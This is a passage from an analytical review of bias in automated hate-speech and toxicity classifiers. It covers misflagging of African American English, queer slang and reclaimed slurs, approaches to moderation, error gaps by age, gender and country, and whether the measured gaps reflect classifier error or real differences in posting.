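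The test also exaggerates how often classifiers flag the language of LGBTQ people, because every template came from a tweet that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) instead collected 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles. One classifier wrongly flagged 7.8% of them and the other 31.2%. The lower rates make sense, since only about 15% of the team's search terms were slurs or potentially offensive. The mistakes weren't confined to slurs, though, as some examples with drag terms such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) also received high toxicity scores.

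### Drag queens and white nationalists

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. When the researchers read the tweets, they found words that sound offensive but have other meanings in LGBTQ speech. For example, one drag queen's tweet congratulating someone for appearing on *American Idol* began "So proud of this bitch".

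The comparison is good evidence that a toxicity score is a poor measure of how hateful an account is, since a white nationalist can express racist views politely. It is weaker evidence about how often Perspective wrongly flagged drag queens, because the two groups wrote different tweets and an account's overall score mixes harmless posts with any abusive ones. Dorn and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to judge the same sentences from different speakers.

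### Meta and race-neutral moderation

Meta, which owns Facebook, is the best-known example of a company that applies the same rules regardless of race, an approach critics call "race-blind". *How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'* (Thakur, 2026) describes press reports that Facebook's automated tools treated hate speech against white people and Black people alike, although the abuse of people of colour was more severe.

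In the same August 2026 article, Thakur writes that companies like Meta choose race-neutral systems to avoid criticism from conservatives or to align with the Trump administration. This is a critic's account of Meta's motives and does not describe its current rules.

Thakur argues that identical treatment is unfair because society doesn't treat people identically. Thakur compares race-neutral moderation to *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to challenge electoral maps that weaken the influence of voters of colour. In both cases, Thakur wants decision-makers to look at results and not only at intent. For example, moderation systems misclassify posts about racism as racist, and so remove or hide what people of colour write about it.

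A supporter of identical rules could accept much of this. The Facebook example concerns the targets of abuse rather than its authors. Moderators can treat more severe abuse more strictly without knowing who wrote it, and they can learn to tell a description of racism from a racist insult. Neither change requires a company to record its users' race. Allowing the n-word only from black users would require such records, and it would give people who wanted to abuse others a reason to lie about their race.

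This is a good reply, but it assumes that a system without information about the author is neutral between authors. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's output with their annotators' decisions about whether to report a post. For the n-word and the homophobic slur, the output was closer to what annotators would do if the author were an outsider. Such a system is therefore more likely to misjudge insiders who use these words among themselves. The b-word was an exception, perhaps because people of all genders now use it casually.

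### Blacksky and community moderation

Another option is to let each community set its own rules. Blacksky, an online community for Black users, does this with labels for particular kinds of abuse. In *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety*, a post on Blacksky's own blog, Lauwerends (2026) says members vote on new labels through a tool called People's Assembly and work with the site's safety team. Existing labels cover anti-Black harassment and "digital misogynoir", abuse aimed at Black women. Lauwerends presents these as protections that mainstream sites don't offer.

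This has advantages for AAE speakers because community members are more likely to understand the dialect and can change a rule that keeps producing mistakes. Users also don't have to prove their race to every moderator if the rules already reflect how the community talks.

But community rules don't always remove the need to consider identity. Blacksky recently added a label for digital blackface, which Lauwerends describes as non-Black people using technology to assume Black identities, or using images of Black people to express their own feelings. Anyone applying this label has to decide whether the author is Black. Voting settles which rule applies, but the low agreement among Chance and colleagues' annotators suggests that some members will still disagree with it.

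Blacksky's description of its system also doesn't include error rates or explain how moderators handle reclaimed slurs. It shows how a community can make rules, but it isn't evidence that the rules reduce mistakes.

### What a system could know about the speaker

The text of a post is the least intrusive source of information about the speaker, because the classifier already has it, but it often doesn't identify them. In Veloso and colleagues' study, volunteers and the main annotator had an agreement score of .66 on whether examples were harmful but only .22 on whether the author belonged to the group mentioned, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary posts might be higher.

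Software can also misread the speaker's intent. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a text-only system for recognising reclaimed slurs. The system classified a sarcastic English question about whether the writer could now use a slur as genuine reclamation, and it missed an Italian post in which the writer applied a slur to themselves. Guessing race from dialect will be wrong for many people. It also reduces privacy, even if the text is public, because it creates a record of something the user may never have disclosed.

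A user's profile can provide more direct clues, such as pronouns or a statement about sexuality. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) tested whether these clues help software recognise reclaimed slurs in 1,086 Italian and 876 Spanish tweets. They used a language model to judge from each tweet and profile whether the author seemed to belong to or support the LGBTQ community. They trained a second model to predict those judgments, then combined it with a model trained to recognise reclaimed slurs.

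The combined system did no better than a simpler one that used the same tweets and profiles without an explicit guess about identity. Its F1 score was .88 in Italian and .64 in Spanish, compared with .90 and .67 for the simpler system. Neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment doesn't show whether profiles help, because both systems used them.

Identity and reclamation are also only loosely connected in the data. The language model classified 430 of the Italian authors' tweets and profiles as showing an LGBTQ affiliation, but only 207 Italian tweets contained a reclaimed slur. At least half of the 430 must therefore have used the term in some other way, possibly as a neutral description. Profiles can also be uninformative. One Spanish tweet with a reclaimed slur came from a user whose profile gave only a profession and a city.

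People choose what to put in a profile but may not expect a company to use it to classify their sexuality. Tedeschini and Fasulo warn about privacy, consent, stereotyping and wrong guesses, and used their labels only to train the model. A site that stored such labels for each user would create a greater risk, because a leak could expose someone who is not openly gay.

Past posts and social connections could reveal more. Díaz and colleagues describe research that used authors' histories to better detect racist and sexist tweets, and follower lists to predict political views. A history of racist posts would be useful evidence about what someone means by the n-word, and a site could use that evidence without guessing their race. But the site would have to track what people write and whom they follow, including people who have never broken a rule.

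Asking users about their identity would at least let them decide what to disclose. But they could easily lie, and checking their answers could mean asking for documents, which would end their anonymity. No document could prove that someone is gay, and many people would reasonably refuse to give a social media company proof of their race.

The relationship between two users may be more useful to know than either person's identity. If they regularly exchange friendly messages, an insult is more likely to be a joke, whatever their race or gender. Analysing their private messages would be very intrusive, but analysing their public replies would be less so because these are already visible. A site could also let recipients say whether a post was unwelcome, which requires no information about race or sexuality. Díaz and colleagues support giving users this kind of input. It would work best for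 insults between individuals, since a recipient who welcomes an antisemitic message cannot consent on behalf of the people it attacks.

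## Error gaps by age, gender and country

The explanations for the AAE gap should apply to other groups too. A classifier that treats swearing and slang as signs of abuse would probably make more mistakes on posts by young people than by older people, and annotators who misread AAE may also misread Singaporean English. There is much less evidence on these groups than on AAE. The main source of data on error rates is one collection of tweets that Huang and colleagues released in 2020.

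### Tweets in five languages

Huang and colleagues requested 16 Twitter datasets from earlier studies and obtained seven. They merged the Founta 2018 dataset and the two Waseem datasets into an English corpus and reduced all labels to "hate speech" or "normal".

| Language | Tweets | Authors | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83,077 | 64,067 | 37.0% |
| Italian | 5,671 | 3,810 | 19.5% |
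| Polish | 10,919 | 86 | 8.9% |
| Portuguese | 1,852 | 600 | 20.5% |
| Spanish | 4,831 | 4,600 | 39.7% |

In English, the "hate speech" label covers about 30,700 tweets. The Founta 2018 dataset has 4,965 hateful tweets, and the two Waseem datasets have 23,758 tweets in total, hateful or not, so together they could supply at most 28,723. The label must therefore also include tweets that Founta's annotators had called something milder, presumably "abusive".

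### Guessing age, race and gender from photos

The team ran each author's profile photo through Face++, a commercial program that estimates age, race and gender from faces, and removed anyone who looked younger than 13. They took each author's country from map coordinates or a place name in the profile. They split the authors into two groups for each trait: men or women, white or non-white, in the corpus's main country or elsewhere, and up to the median age or above it. The median age in English was 29, so the "older" English group includes everyone who looked 30 or over.

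To check the program, three crowdworkers judged the photos of 50 users in each language. The program matched the majority's judgment for 82.8% of users on age, 88.4% on race and 94.4% on gender. Because the workers looked at the same photos, this check would miss users whose photos showed someone else.

Random mistakes in sorting authors into groups make a gap look smaller than it is. For English users, the program matched the workers on age 86% of the time. If 14% of the authors in each age group belong in the other, and Y and O are the actual false positive rates for younger and older authors, then the measured rates are .86Y + .14O for the younger group and .86O + .14Y for the older group. These differ by .72(Y − O), so a measured gap of 11.8 percentage points would mean an actual gap of about 16. Mistakes that aren't random could make the measured gap too large or too small.

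Photos also leave out people who don't show their faces. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a toolkit for making classifiers treat groups more equally, uses the same corpus but has gender labels for only about 55,000 of the 83,000 English tweets. People who post anonymously may write differently, so the error gaps may not apply to them.

### What a tweet reveals about its author

Huang and colleagues also tested whether models could predict an author's traits from a single tweet. For each trait, they trained three logistic regression models on 70% of the English tweets and tested them on the rest. One used words and pairs of words, another used counts of parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, and the third used the mix of topics in each tweet. Random guessing would be right half the time.

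Age was the easiest trait to predict, and words were the most useful clue. Words such as "adorable", "yoga" and "stressed" pointed to a female author, while words such as "players", "match", "idiot" and "fucking" pointed to a male author. A classifier that reacts to insults and swearing is therefore reacting to words more typical of men in this corpus.

Unexpectedly, the n-word, "ass" and "bitches" pointed to a white author, whereas Davidson and colleagues had found the n-word and the b-word more often in AAE-aligned tweets. Huang and colleagues see this as an advantage of grouping authors by photo instead of by wording.

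Their objection to dialect models is reasonable, but the result is weak evidence about who uses the n-word. The team compared white authors with everyone else, including Asian and Latino authors, so the comparison would not show it if Black authors used the word most. The words associated with non-white authors also included odd ones such as "feminism", "blocked", "freebsd" (an operating system) and "wadhwa" (a surname), which suggests that many of the tweets came from a few accounts or arguments. If so, the n-word could be associated with white authors simply because those arguments were about something else.

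### The gaps in English

Huang and colleagues trained four types of classifier on the corpus. Lin, He and colleagues later trained another version of BERT on it in *Model and Evaluation* (2023). The table gives the false positive equality difference for each trait in English. Each trait has only two groups, so this is the difference between their false positive rates. The last column gives the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful tweet higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of .5.

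| Classifier | Age | Race | Country | Gender | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | .104 | .056 | .053 | .056 | .92 |
| Convolutional network | .083 | .029 | .063 | .056 | .93 |
| Recurrent network | .118 | .063 | .061 | .055 | .94 |
| BERT (Huang and colleagues) | .012 | .009 | .001 | .009 | .58 |
| BERT (Lin and colleagues) | .098 | .049 | .074 | .050 | .93 |

The recurrent network, which processes a tweet one word at a time, flagged harmless tweets from one age group 11.8 percentage points more often than those from the other. The gap was largest for age with every classifier that worked well. The English test set contained up to 7,900 harmless tweets, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

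Huang and colleagues suggest that their version of BERT ranked tweets badly because it had learned from long Wikipedia articles, which are very different from tweets. Lin and colleagues' results count against this explanation, since their BERT model ranked tweets about as well as the other classifiers did. Its gaps were also about as large as those of the other classifiers, so the small gaps in Huang and colleagues' version are weak evidence about whether BERT treats groups fairly.

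Classifiers missed hate speech at more similar rates across groups. The recurrent network's false negative equality difference was .041 for age, .024 for country, .013 for gender and .008 for race.

The age gap is larger than the race gap, but the race gap may understate the effect of dialect because many non-white authors don't write in AAE. In Sap and colleagues' test, a classifier trained on the Founta 2018 dataset wrongly labelled tweets as abusive more often in AAE than in white-aligned English, by 21.5 percentage points. That difference is nearly twice the age gap, although the two studies used different data and labels.

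### Which age group is worse off

Huang and colleagues did not publish the rates for each group, so their figures don't show which age group is worse off. It is probably younger authors, because they use more slang, stretched spellings and angry words, but this is only a guess based on how people write.

Merging datasets may also have created part of the gap. The Waseem and Founta datasets cover different subjects, and their annotators followed different instructions. If one dataset has younger authors and is harder to classify, an age gap would appear in the merged data even if age made no difference within either dataset. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling may have varied. Measuring the age gap separately in each dataset would show how much merging contributed, but they report only the combined figures.

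More recent research on age has mostly studied annotators, readers and victims. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports that teenagers and young adults tend to label less content as hateful than other annotators, while middle-aged and older people tend to label more. This may be because younger people are used to rough language on social media. If so, a dataset labeled mostly by older people could contain many harmless posts by young people mislabeled as hateful.

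However, young people find some language toxic that others mostly consider harmless, and *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) examines such language. *ChildGuard* (2025) covers hate speech aimed at children. All the models it tests detect this speech less well when the targets are younger children than when they are teenagers. Neither study measures how often classifiers wrongly flag posts because of the author's age, and there is little evidence about how often classifiers misjudge posts by younger or older people.

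### Results outside English

Huang and colleagues report that classifiers for Spanish and Portuguese were most uneven by country, while those for Polish and Italian were most uneven by age and gender. These results are much less reliable than the English ones. The Portuguese false positive gaps show why:

| Trait | Logistic regression | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | BERT (Lin and colleagues) |
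|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | .044 | .096 | .045 | .229 |
| Gender | .007 | .013 | .083 | .146 |
| Country | .026 | .122 | .004 | .168 |
| Race | .005 | .033 | .054 | .008 |

No trait consistently has the largest error gap. Huang and colleagues based their conclusion about country on the sum of the false positive and false negative gaps. By that measure, country had the largest gap for logistic regression (.119) and the convolutional network (.232), but the smallest for the recurrent network (.026). In Spanish, Lin and colleagues found the largest false positive gap by gender (.180), compared with .053 by country.

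Small samples probably explain much of this. The Portuguese test set had about 280 tweets, of which about 220 were harmless. An even split would put 110 of those in each group. If a classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets from both groups at the same underlying rate of 20%, chance alone would produce a measured gap of more than five percentage points in about one test out of three. The classifiers were also poor, with AUCs between .63 and .72.

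The Polish dataset has more tweets, but they come from only 86 people. The accounts were chosen for their popularity and supplied an average of 127 tweets each. About a third of the account holders, roughly 28 people, were women. If a few of those women wrote mostly about politics, a classifier's mistakes on political tweets would look like a gender gap.

*OxonFair* compares the share of hateful tweets that a BERT model caught in different groups of authors. The gap between groups was 21.4 percentage points in Polish and 17.3 in Portuguese, the two languages with the fewest authors, but only 5.1 in English. The Polish and Portuguese classifiers may be less fair, but small samples also tend to produce large gaps.

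In Italian, the size of the error gap can depend heavily on the classifier. The three older classifiers all had false positive gaps of 18 to 21 points between age groups. Lin and colleagues' BERT model had a gap of only two points by age, but one of 14 points by gender.

### Men, women and AAE

The gender gap in English was between five and six points with every classifier that worked well. Men swear slightly more than women on average, so their posts may be wrongly flagged more often, but the published figures don't show this. Several studies have instead examined whether annotators label men's tweets more harshly, especially those in AAE.

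Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, examined 91,951 tweets from the Founta 2018 dataset. They used Blodgett's dialect model to sort tweets by race and trained another program to guess gender from wording. The gender program was right about 70% of the time.

AAE tweets were up to 3.7 times as likely as others to be labeled "abusive", and gender made little difference. Gender mattered more for the label "hateful". Tweets that the programs classified as both AAE and male were up to 77% more likely than other tweets to have this label. Those classified as AAE and female were only slightly more likely to have it than white-aligned tweets. The results were similar after controlling for whether a tweet's language resembled that of Democrats or Republicans.

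Kim and colleagues warn that errors in guessing gender could account for the 77% figure. The n-word makes this a serious possibility. It was one of the words most typical of men in Huang and colleagues' corpus, so a program that guesses gender from wording might classify a tweet as male because it contains the word, and the dialect model might classify it as AAE for the same reason. Classifiers trained on the Founta 2018 dataset label more than 90% of tweets with the "-a" form of the word hateful, so the dataset's annotators presumably often labeled such tweets hateful too. Tweets containing the word could then produce a link between "AAE male" and "hateful", whoever wrote them.

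Sap and colleagues' results support this interpretation. In the same dataset, the correlation between AAE and "hateful" fell by two thirds when they left out tweets with the n-word. Kim and colleagues did not repeat their analysis without those tweets.

*Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (2022) concludes from three datasets that annotators disproportionately label African American English (AAE), masculine and AAE-masculine tweets as hateful and offensive. In all three datasets, however, masculine tweets were more likely to be labeled "hateful", while feminine tweets were more likely to be labeled "offensive". A site that removes only hate speech might therefore treat men more harshly, while one that hides anything offensive might treat women more harshly. Each tweeter's gender was a guess based on wording, and about one guess in five was wrong.

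*Intersectional Identities and Machine Learning* (Fitzsimons, 2022) used a similar method and found that language associated with white people was most likely to be labeled "normal". None of these studies can show whether annotators treated similar tweets differently, because the groups wrote different tweets. An experiment could test this by showing annotators the same tweet with a man's or a woman's name attached, much as Sap and colleagues did with dialect and race. Kim and colleagues point out that nobody had yet run such an experiment for race and gender combined.

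### Raters from five countries

The country gap for English compares authors in the United States with authors everywhere else, so it can't show whether classifiers make more mistakes on Nigerian English than on British English. Studies of raters and datasets help explain why such differences might exist.

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label the same 1,580 posts as hate or not. Of these, 980 came from an existing dataset with mainly North American content. The team found the other 600 on Reddit and YouTube, 150 from each country except the United States, by searching for words that local people had suggested. Five people from each country rated every post, and the majority decided that country's label.

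Raters from all five countries agreed on only 56.2% of posts. In one case, raters in four countries labelled a racist joke about Harlem as hate, but those in South Africa did not, perhaps because they didn't know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood. In another, British and Australian raters considered a complaint about Malays' attitude hateful, while raters in Singapore, where Malays are a large minority, did not. Knowing more about a place can therefore make a post seem either more or less hateful.

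Nationality has less effect than the 56.2% figure suggests, because people in the same country disagree too. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two groups of five ratings at random, regardless of country, and compared the groups' majority labels. The random groups agreed on about 81% of posts, and pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, so nationality reduced agreement by only about two percentage points.

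Some pairs of countries differed more than this. Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0% of posts, seven points below the random groups, while Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7%, above the random groups. But the team recruited Singaporeans through one company, Americans through another and everyone else through a third. Differences between the companies' workers could explain some of Singapore's disagreement with the other countries.

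The researchers also looked for reasons behind the disagreements in a sample of 400 posts. Sarcasm was the most common reason, followed by raters' personal opinions on divisive subjects, swearing and missing context. Unfamiliar dialect was not one of their categories, so the study doesn't show how often raters misunderstood a local word or construction.

These differences affect how accurate a classifier appears. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4, now several generations old, to label the posts, it matched American labels 80.6% of the time and Singaporean ones 74.7%. A gap remained on posts where all five raters from a country agreed, with accuracy of 95.3% for American labels and 87.1% for Singaporean ones, so lower agreement among Singaporean raters probably doesn't fully explain it. When GPT-4 was asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", its accuracy on Singaporean labels fell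 slightly, to 73.3%.

That comparison shows whose standards a model follows, but comparing its accuracy on posts from different places comes closer to showing whose posts it misjudges. Measured against South African labels, GPT-4 correctly classified 80.6% of the mainly North American posts and 73.8% of those from the other four countries. Local vocabulary may explain the drop, but the second set also includes many comments on news videos, which may be harder to classify wherever they come from.

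### Which countries the datasets represent

If a dataset contains few posts from a country, a classifier has little chance to learn how people there write. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how many tweets in public English, Arabic and Spanish hate speech datasets came from each country. They located each tweet's author by map coordinates where available, and otherwise by the location in the author's profile.

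Most of the English tweets came from the United States and Britain. Jordan dominated the Arabic tweets, and Chile and Spain dominated the Spanish ones. Relative to their numbers of speakers, India, Nigeria and Pakistan were underrepresented among authors writing in English, as were Egypt, Algeria and Iraq in Arabic, and Colombia, Venezuela and Peru in Spanish.

In English, most of the imbalance between countries comes from relying on Twitter, since each country's share of the hate speech datasets closely follows its share of Twitter users (a correlation of .99). The correlation is only .43 for Spanish and .21 for Arabic, where researchers often chose a country on purpose. The largest Arabic dataset, for example, focuses on users in Jordan. Such a choice does little harm if the people who use the dataset know about it, but a company that trains a classifier on Jordanian tweets and uses it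 in Morocco may have problems.

The English figures leave out most of the posts, because the team could find a location for only 8% of those in the English datasets, compared with 27% for Spanish and 52% for Arabic. Many tweets had disappeared, and some users give no location or write something like "Planet Earth". People in some countries may also be more willing than people elsewhere to say where they live.

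Tonneau and colleagues expect classifiers to produce more false positives and false negatives for under-represented countries. "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation for "Pakistani" in Pakistan but a racial slur in Britain, so a classifier trained on British tweets could wrongly flag ordinary posts by Pakistanis. The Spanish verb "fregar" can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain that it lacks in Ecuador. False negatives are likely when the targets of hate differ between countries. The Fulani, an ethnic group, are a common target in Nigeria, but a dataset of American and British tweets would contain few insults aimed at them.

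Annotators can add to these errors if they come from a different country than the people who wrote the posts. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets state where both the posts and the annotators come from, and the countries at least partly match. None of the English datasets states both. Someone choosing an English dataset to moderate posts in Nigeria therefore can't tell from its documentation whether any Nigerians wrote or labelled the tweets.

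These are good reasons to expect errors, but Tonneau and colleagues did not test any classifiers. Evidence on regional dialects is also limited. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) examines how consistently language models judge toxicity across varieties of Arabic (including Moroccan and Egyptian), Bengali, English and German. A model could be consistent without being accurate, for example by wrongly flagging the same harmless sentence in every variety.

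## Whether the gap is error or a real difference in what people write

A classifier trained on the Davidson 2017 dataset flagged 22.2% of AAE-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive, compared with 8.4% of white-aligned ones. Researchers usually treat this gap as bias. A sceptic would reply that nobody has labelled those tweets, so the AAE-aligned ones may contain more offensive material, in which case an accurate classifier should flag them more often.

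### The assumption of equal toxicity

A gap in flagging rates proves bias only if the groups post harmful content about equally often. Sap and colleagues assume this without testing it. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the two sets of tweets really contain different amounts of abuse.

The gap could reflect a real difference in what people write, because some groups swear more than others. In *Expressively vulgar*, Cachola, Holgate and colleagues (2018) studied 4,132 American Twitter users who reported their own age, gender and other traits in a survey. Younger users swore in a larger share of their tweets (a correlation of −.233 between age and swearing), as did less religious and more liberal users. Men swore in 3.3% of their tweets on average and women in 3.1%. If "offensive" covers all swearing, a classifier that made no mistakes would still flag young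 people more often than old people. The study did not compare racial groups.

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning have names for the two positions. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) describes "what you see is what you get", the assumption that recorded data closely match what researchers want to measure. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) contrasts this with "we're all equal", the assumption that groups don't differ in what researchers want to measure, so any difference in the data comes from how they were recorded. It gives the example of two groups that commit crimes equally often but are arrested at different rates.

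Someone who takes annotators' labels at face value assumes that the labels reflect real differences between groups, while Sap and colleagues assume that the groups write harmful posts at the same rate. Collecting more unlabelled tweets can't settle the dispute, because they don't show the true rate of harmful posts. Both assumptions may be wrong, since AAE speakers could swear more than other people while annotators also mislabel many of their harmless tweets.

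### Circular dialect scores

The sceptic can also question how researchers identify AAE. Blodgett's model scores a tweet by its words, and classifiers flag some of the same words. Davidson and colleagues warn that this overlap may contribute to the gaps they found.

Suppose African American users write 1,000 tweets, 100 of which contain a swear word that the dialect model treats as typical of AAE. The model labels those 100 tweets as AAE, along with 200 others that have different features of the dialect. The word appears in 10% of the users' tweets but in 33% of the 300 labeled AAE. A classifier that flags only this word would flag that 33% and none of the other 700 tweets, even though the same people wrote both sets. Part of a measured gap can therefore come from how researchers sorted the tweets, rather than from classifier error or a real difference between groups of people.

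This problem is probably worse for Sap and colleagues, who sorted individual tweets, than for Davidson and colleagues, who averaged scores across all of each user's tweets. One word can dominate the score of a nine-word tweet but has little effect on an average over hundreds of tweets.

The circularity is also limited because Blodgett and colleagues derived the scores from where people tweeted, so a swear word counts as AAE only if it was more common in tweets from black neighbourhoods. The method can exaggerate a difference in vocabulary, but it is unlikely to produce a large one where none exists.

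Huang and colleagues, who grouped authors by profile photo, found that the n-word was associated with white authors instead. If that held for tweets in general, the word's link to AAE would look like a product of the dialect model. Their result is a good reason not to rely on a single way of grouping authors, but it is weak evidence about who uses the word, partly because much of their corpus came from keyword searches.

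### How much two words could explain

Word frequencies roughly indicate how much of the gap comes from vocabulary. In Davidson and colleagues' data, the "-a" form of the n-word appears in 2.25% of AAE-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 2.1 percentage points. The b-word appears in 1.7% and 0.5%, a difference of 1.2 points. If the classifier flagged every tweet containing either word, and did so only because of those words, they would account for 3.3 points of the 13.8-point gap, or about 24%.

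The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The classifier flags every tweet with either word. This is nearly true, since it flagged more than 99% of them in both groups.
- No tweet contains both words. Any that do count twice, which probably makes 3.3 points too high.
- The tweets would have escaped a flag without the word. Some contain other swearing or real insults, so this also makes the estimate too high.
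- The counts include every form of the words. If they leave out plurals and altered spellings, 3.3 points is too low.

The calculation also leaves out any tweets that the classifier flags because it has learned to associate harmless AAE words with the n-word.

Removing all tweets with either word would leave flagging rates of about 19.0% for AAE-aligned tweets and 7.8% for white-aligned ones, lowering the ratio between the groups only from 2.6 to 2.4. For the classifier trained on the Founta 2018 dataset, the two words could explain about 22% of a 14.8-point gap in "hateful" and "abusive" labels combined. They could explain a larger share, about 40%, of the 3.5-point gap in "sexism" labels for the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data.

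The sceptic can point out that swearing in general could explain much more of the gap than the n-word and the b-word do. Harris and colleagues managed to replace the swearing in about 6,000 of 50,000 strongly AAE tweets (12%). Their Davidson model had flagged nearly all of those 6,000, which made up about 40% of all the tweets it flagged in the full set. Measuring how much of the gap swearing explains would require the same figures for white-aligned tweets.

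### Evidence that some of the gap is error

Grouping authors by self-reported race avoids the circularity. When Sap and colleagues did this with a classifier trained on the Davidson 2017 dataset, the gap in the average probability of "offensive" shrank from 20.2 points to 6.5. Circular scoring and African Americans' use of standard English may each explain part of this drop. The remaining gap can't come from sorting authors by their words, but it could come from a real difference in what they wrote.

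Sap and colleagues also correlated Perspective's toxicity scores with dialect and race. The correlation with AAE was .310 in the Davidson 2017 dataset and .453 in Founta's, but only .056 in 100,000 random tweets from Blodgett's collection. In random tweets by people who had reported their race, the correlation with being African American was .042. This suggests that datasets built with word lists greatly exaggerate the link between AAE and toxicity.

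Such small correlations don't mean the gap is trivial, though. Suppose African Americans write a tenth of all tweets, and a tool flags 20% of theirs and 13.5% of everyone else's. The tool is then about 1.5 times as likely to flag a tweet by an African American as one by anyone else, but the correlation between race and flagging is only about .06.

Davidson and colleagues argue that gaps tend to persist even among tweets that share a keyword. This argument is limited because the classifiers with the largest gaps flagged almost every such tweet, so the overall share flagged could hardly differ between groups. The two Waseem classifiers still showed a gap, but the two groups' tweets may have differed in their other words.

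Paired sentences test for error more directly because they hold the meaning constant. "I saw his ass yesterday" isn't more hostile than "I saw him yesterday", so a difference in behaviour can't justify its much higher Perspective score. The same reasoning applies to the paired messages that language models labelled toxic more often in AAE. These tests show that dialect causes some errors, but not how much of the gap in real tweets comes from them, because researchers wrote or chose the sentences and people may not use them in those proportions.

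### Swearing and hostility

The argument that the gap reflects a real difference in what people write is much stronger for swearing than for hate. Of the 13.8-point gap, 10.8 points come from the label "offensive" and only 3.0 from "hate speech". Many of the extra "offensive" flags are correct if the label means that a tweet contains swearing, but many are mistakes if it means that a site should hide the tweet.

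Holgate, Cachola and colleagues (2018), in *Why Swear?*, measured how often swearing is hostile. They had seven American crowdworkers judge the purpose of each of the 8,524 swear words in 7,800 tweets by the same survey respondents. Only 15.2% expressed aggression. About 30% added emphasis, 25% expressed the writer's emotions and 17% were a manner of speaking. Another 4.7% signalled membership of a social group, and the rest weren't really vulgar, as in the film title *Kick Ass 2*.

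The use of individual words varied widely. The "-a" form of the n-word signalled group identity in 85.7% of cases, and "ass" was aggressive in about 16%. The singular b-word was aggressive in about 58%, so there is some reason for a classifier to treat it as a warning sign. But even aggressive swearing usually isn't hate speech, since someone can insult a stranger without attacking a group.

The crowdworkers may have overestimated aggression, since they sometimes mistook signals of group identity for it. Holgate and colleagues suggest that telling the two apart may require knowing more about the author.

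More swearing therefore doesn't imply proportionally more hostility. In Cachola and colleagues' data, younger people were more likely than older people to swear in positive tweets, although the correlation was weak (−.107). A classifier that treats all swearing as hostile would misjudge young people more often, because they swear more and their swearing is more often positive. But Holgate and colleagues found no significant relationship between age and the share of swearing that was aggressive. If that share is the same at every age, people who swear more also post more aggressive tweets in total, so there could still be some real difference between age groups.

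A real difference in abuse would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole gap. Even if no white-aligned tweets were abusive, 13.8% of AAE-aligned tweets would have to be. Founta and colleagues estimate that 0.1% to 3% of all tweets are abusive, depending on the label, so the AAE-aligned rate would have to be more than four times the top of that range. A difference of that size in swearing is much easier to believe, since Harris and colleagues were able to replace swearing in about 12% of the AAE tweets they studied.

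Toxicity scores can also rank posts in the wrong order. Resende and colleagues report that Perspective gave a complaint containing the words "The police murder us" a higher toxicity score than "African-Americans deserve to die respectfully." A classifier that makes this mistake could flag a group's posts more often because its members describe violence against them.

### When the labels are wrong

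False positive rates depend on annotators' decisions about which posts are harmless, and annotators' mistakes can make the measured rates too high or too low. This problem remains even though comparing the rates seems to avoid the assumption of equal toxicity by considering only harmless posts.

Suppose annotators label 600 of 1,000 AAE tweets harmless and 400 offensive, but 100 of those 400 are really harmless. A classifier that flags 60 of the 600 has a measured false positive rate of 10%. If it also flags all 100 mislabelled tweets, its true rate is 160/700, or 22.9%. If it flags none of them, its true rate is 60/700, or 8.6%.

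Now suppose annotators also label 600 of 1,000 white-aligned tweets harmless, but miss that 50 of the 600 express racism politely. The classifier again flags 60 of the 600. If those 60 include all 50 racist tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged only 10 of the 550 harmless tweets. If they include none of the racist tweets, it wrongly flagged 60.

| Tweets | Measured false positive rate | Lowest possible true rate | Highest possible true rate |
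|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 10.0% | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| White-aligned | 10.0% | 1.8% | 10.9% |

The measured gap is zero, but the true gap could favour either group. The measured AAE rate is more likely to be too low than too high. It is too low whenever the classifier flags more than 10 of the 100 mislabelled tweets, and a classifier trained on similar annotators' labels will probably repeat more than 10 of their mistakes.

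Criminal justice has the same problem, because courts know who was arrested again but not who committed another crime. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They supposed that white defendants reoffended as often as black defendants but that police missed more of the crimes by white defendants. In most versions of this scenario, the true differences in error rates would be larger than the measured ones. They also found that a small bias in the labels could reverse the direction of a gap.

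Label errors do less damage when they are equally common in every group. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that, under this condition, a classifier with equal error rates across groups on the flawed labels also catches the same share of truly positive cases in each group. If annotators misread AAE more often than other English, the guarantee no longer holds, and a classifier can look fair when measured against the flawed labels while treating the groups unequally.

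### Why the error rates can't all be equal

Even with perfect labels, a classifier that makes mistakes can't be fair in every sense if groups differ in how often they post harmful content. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives this from an equation:

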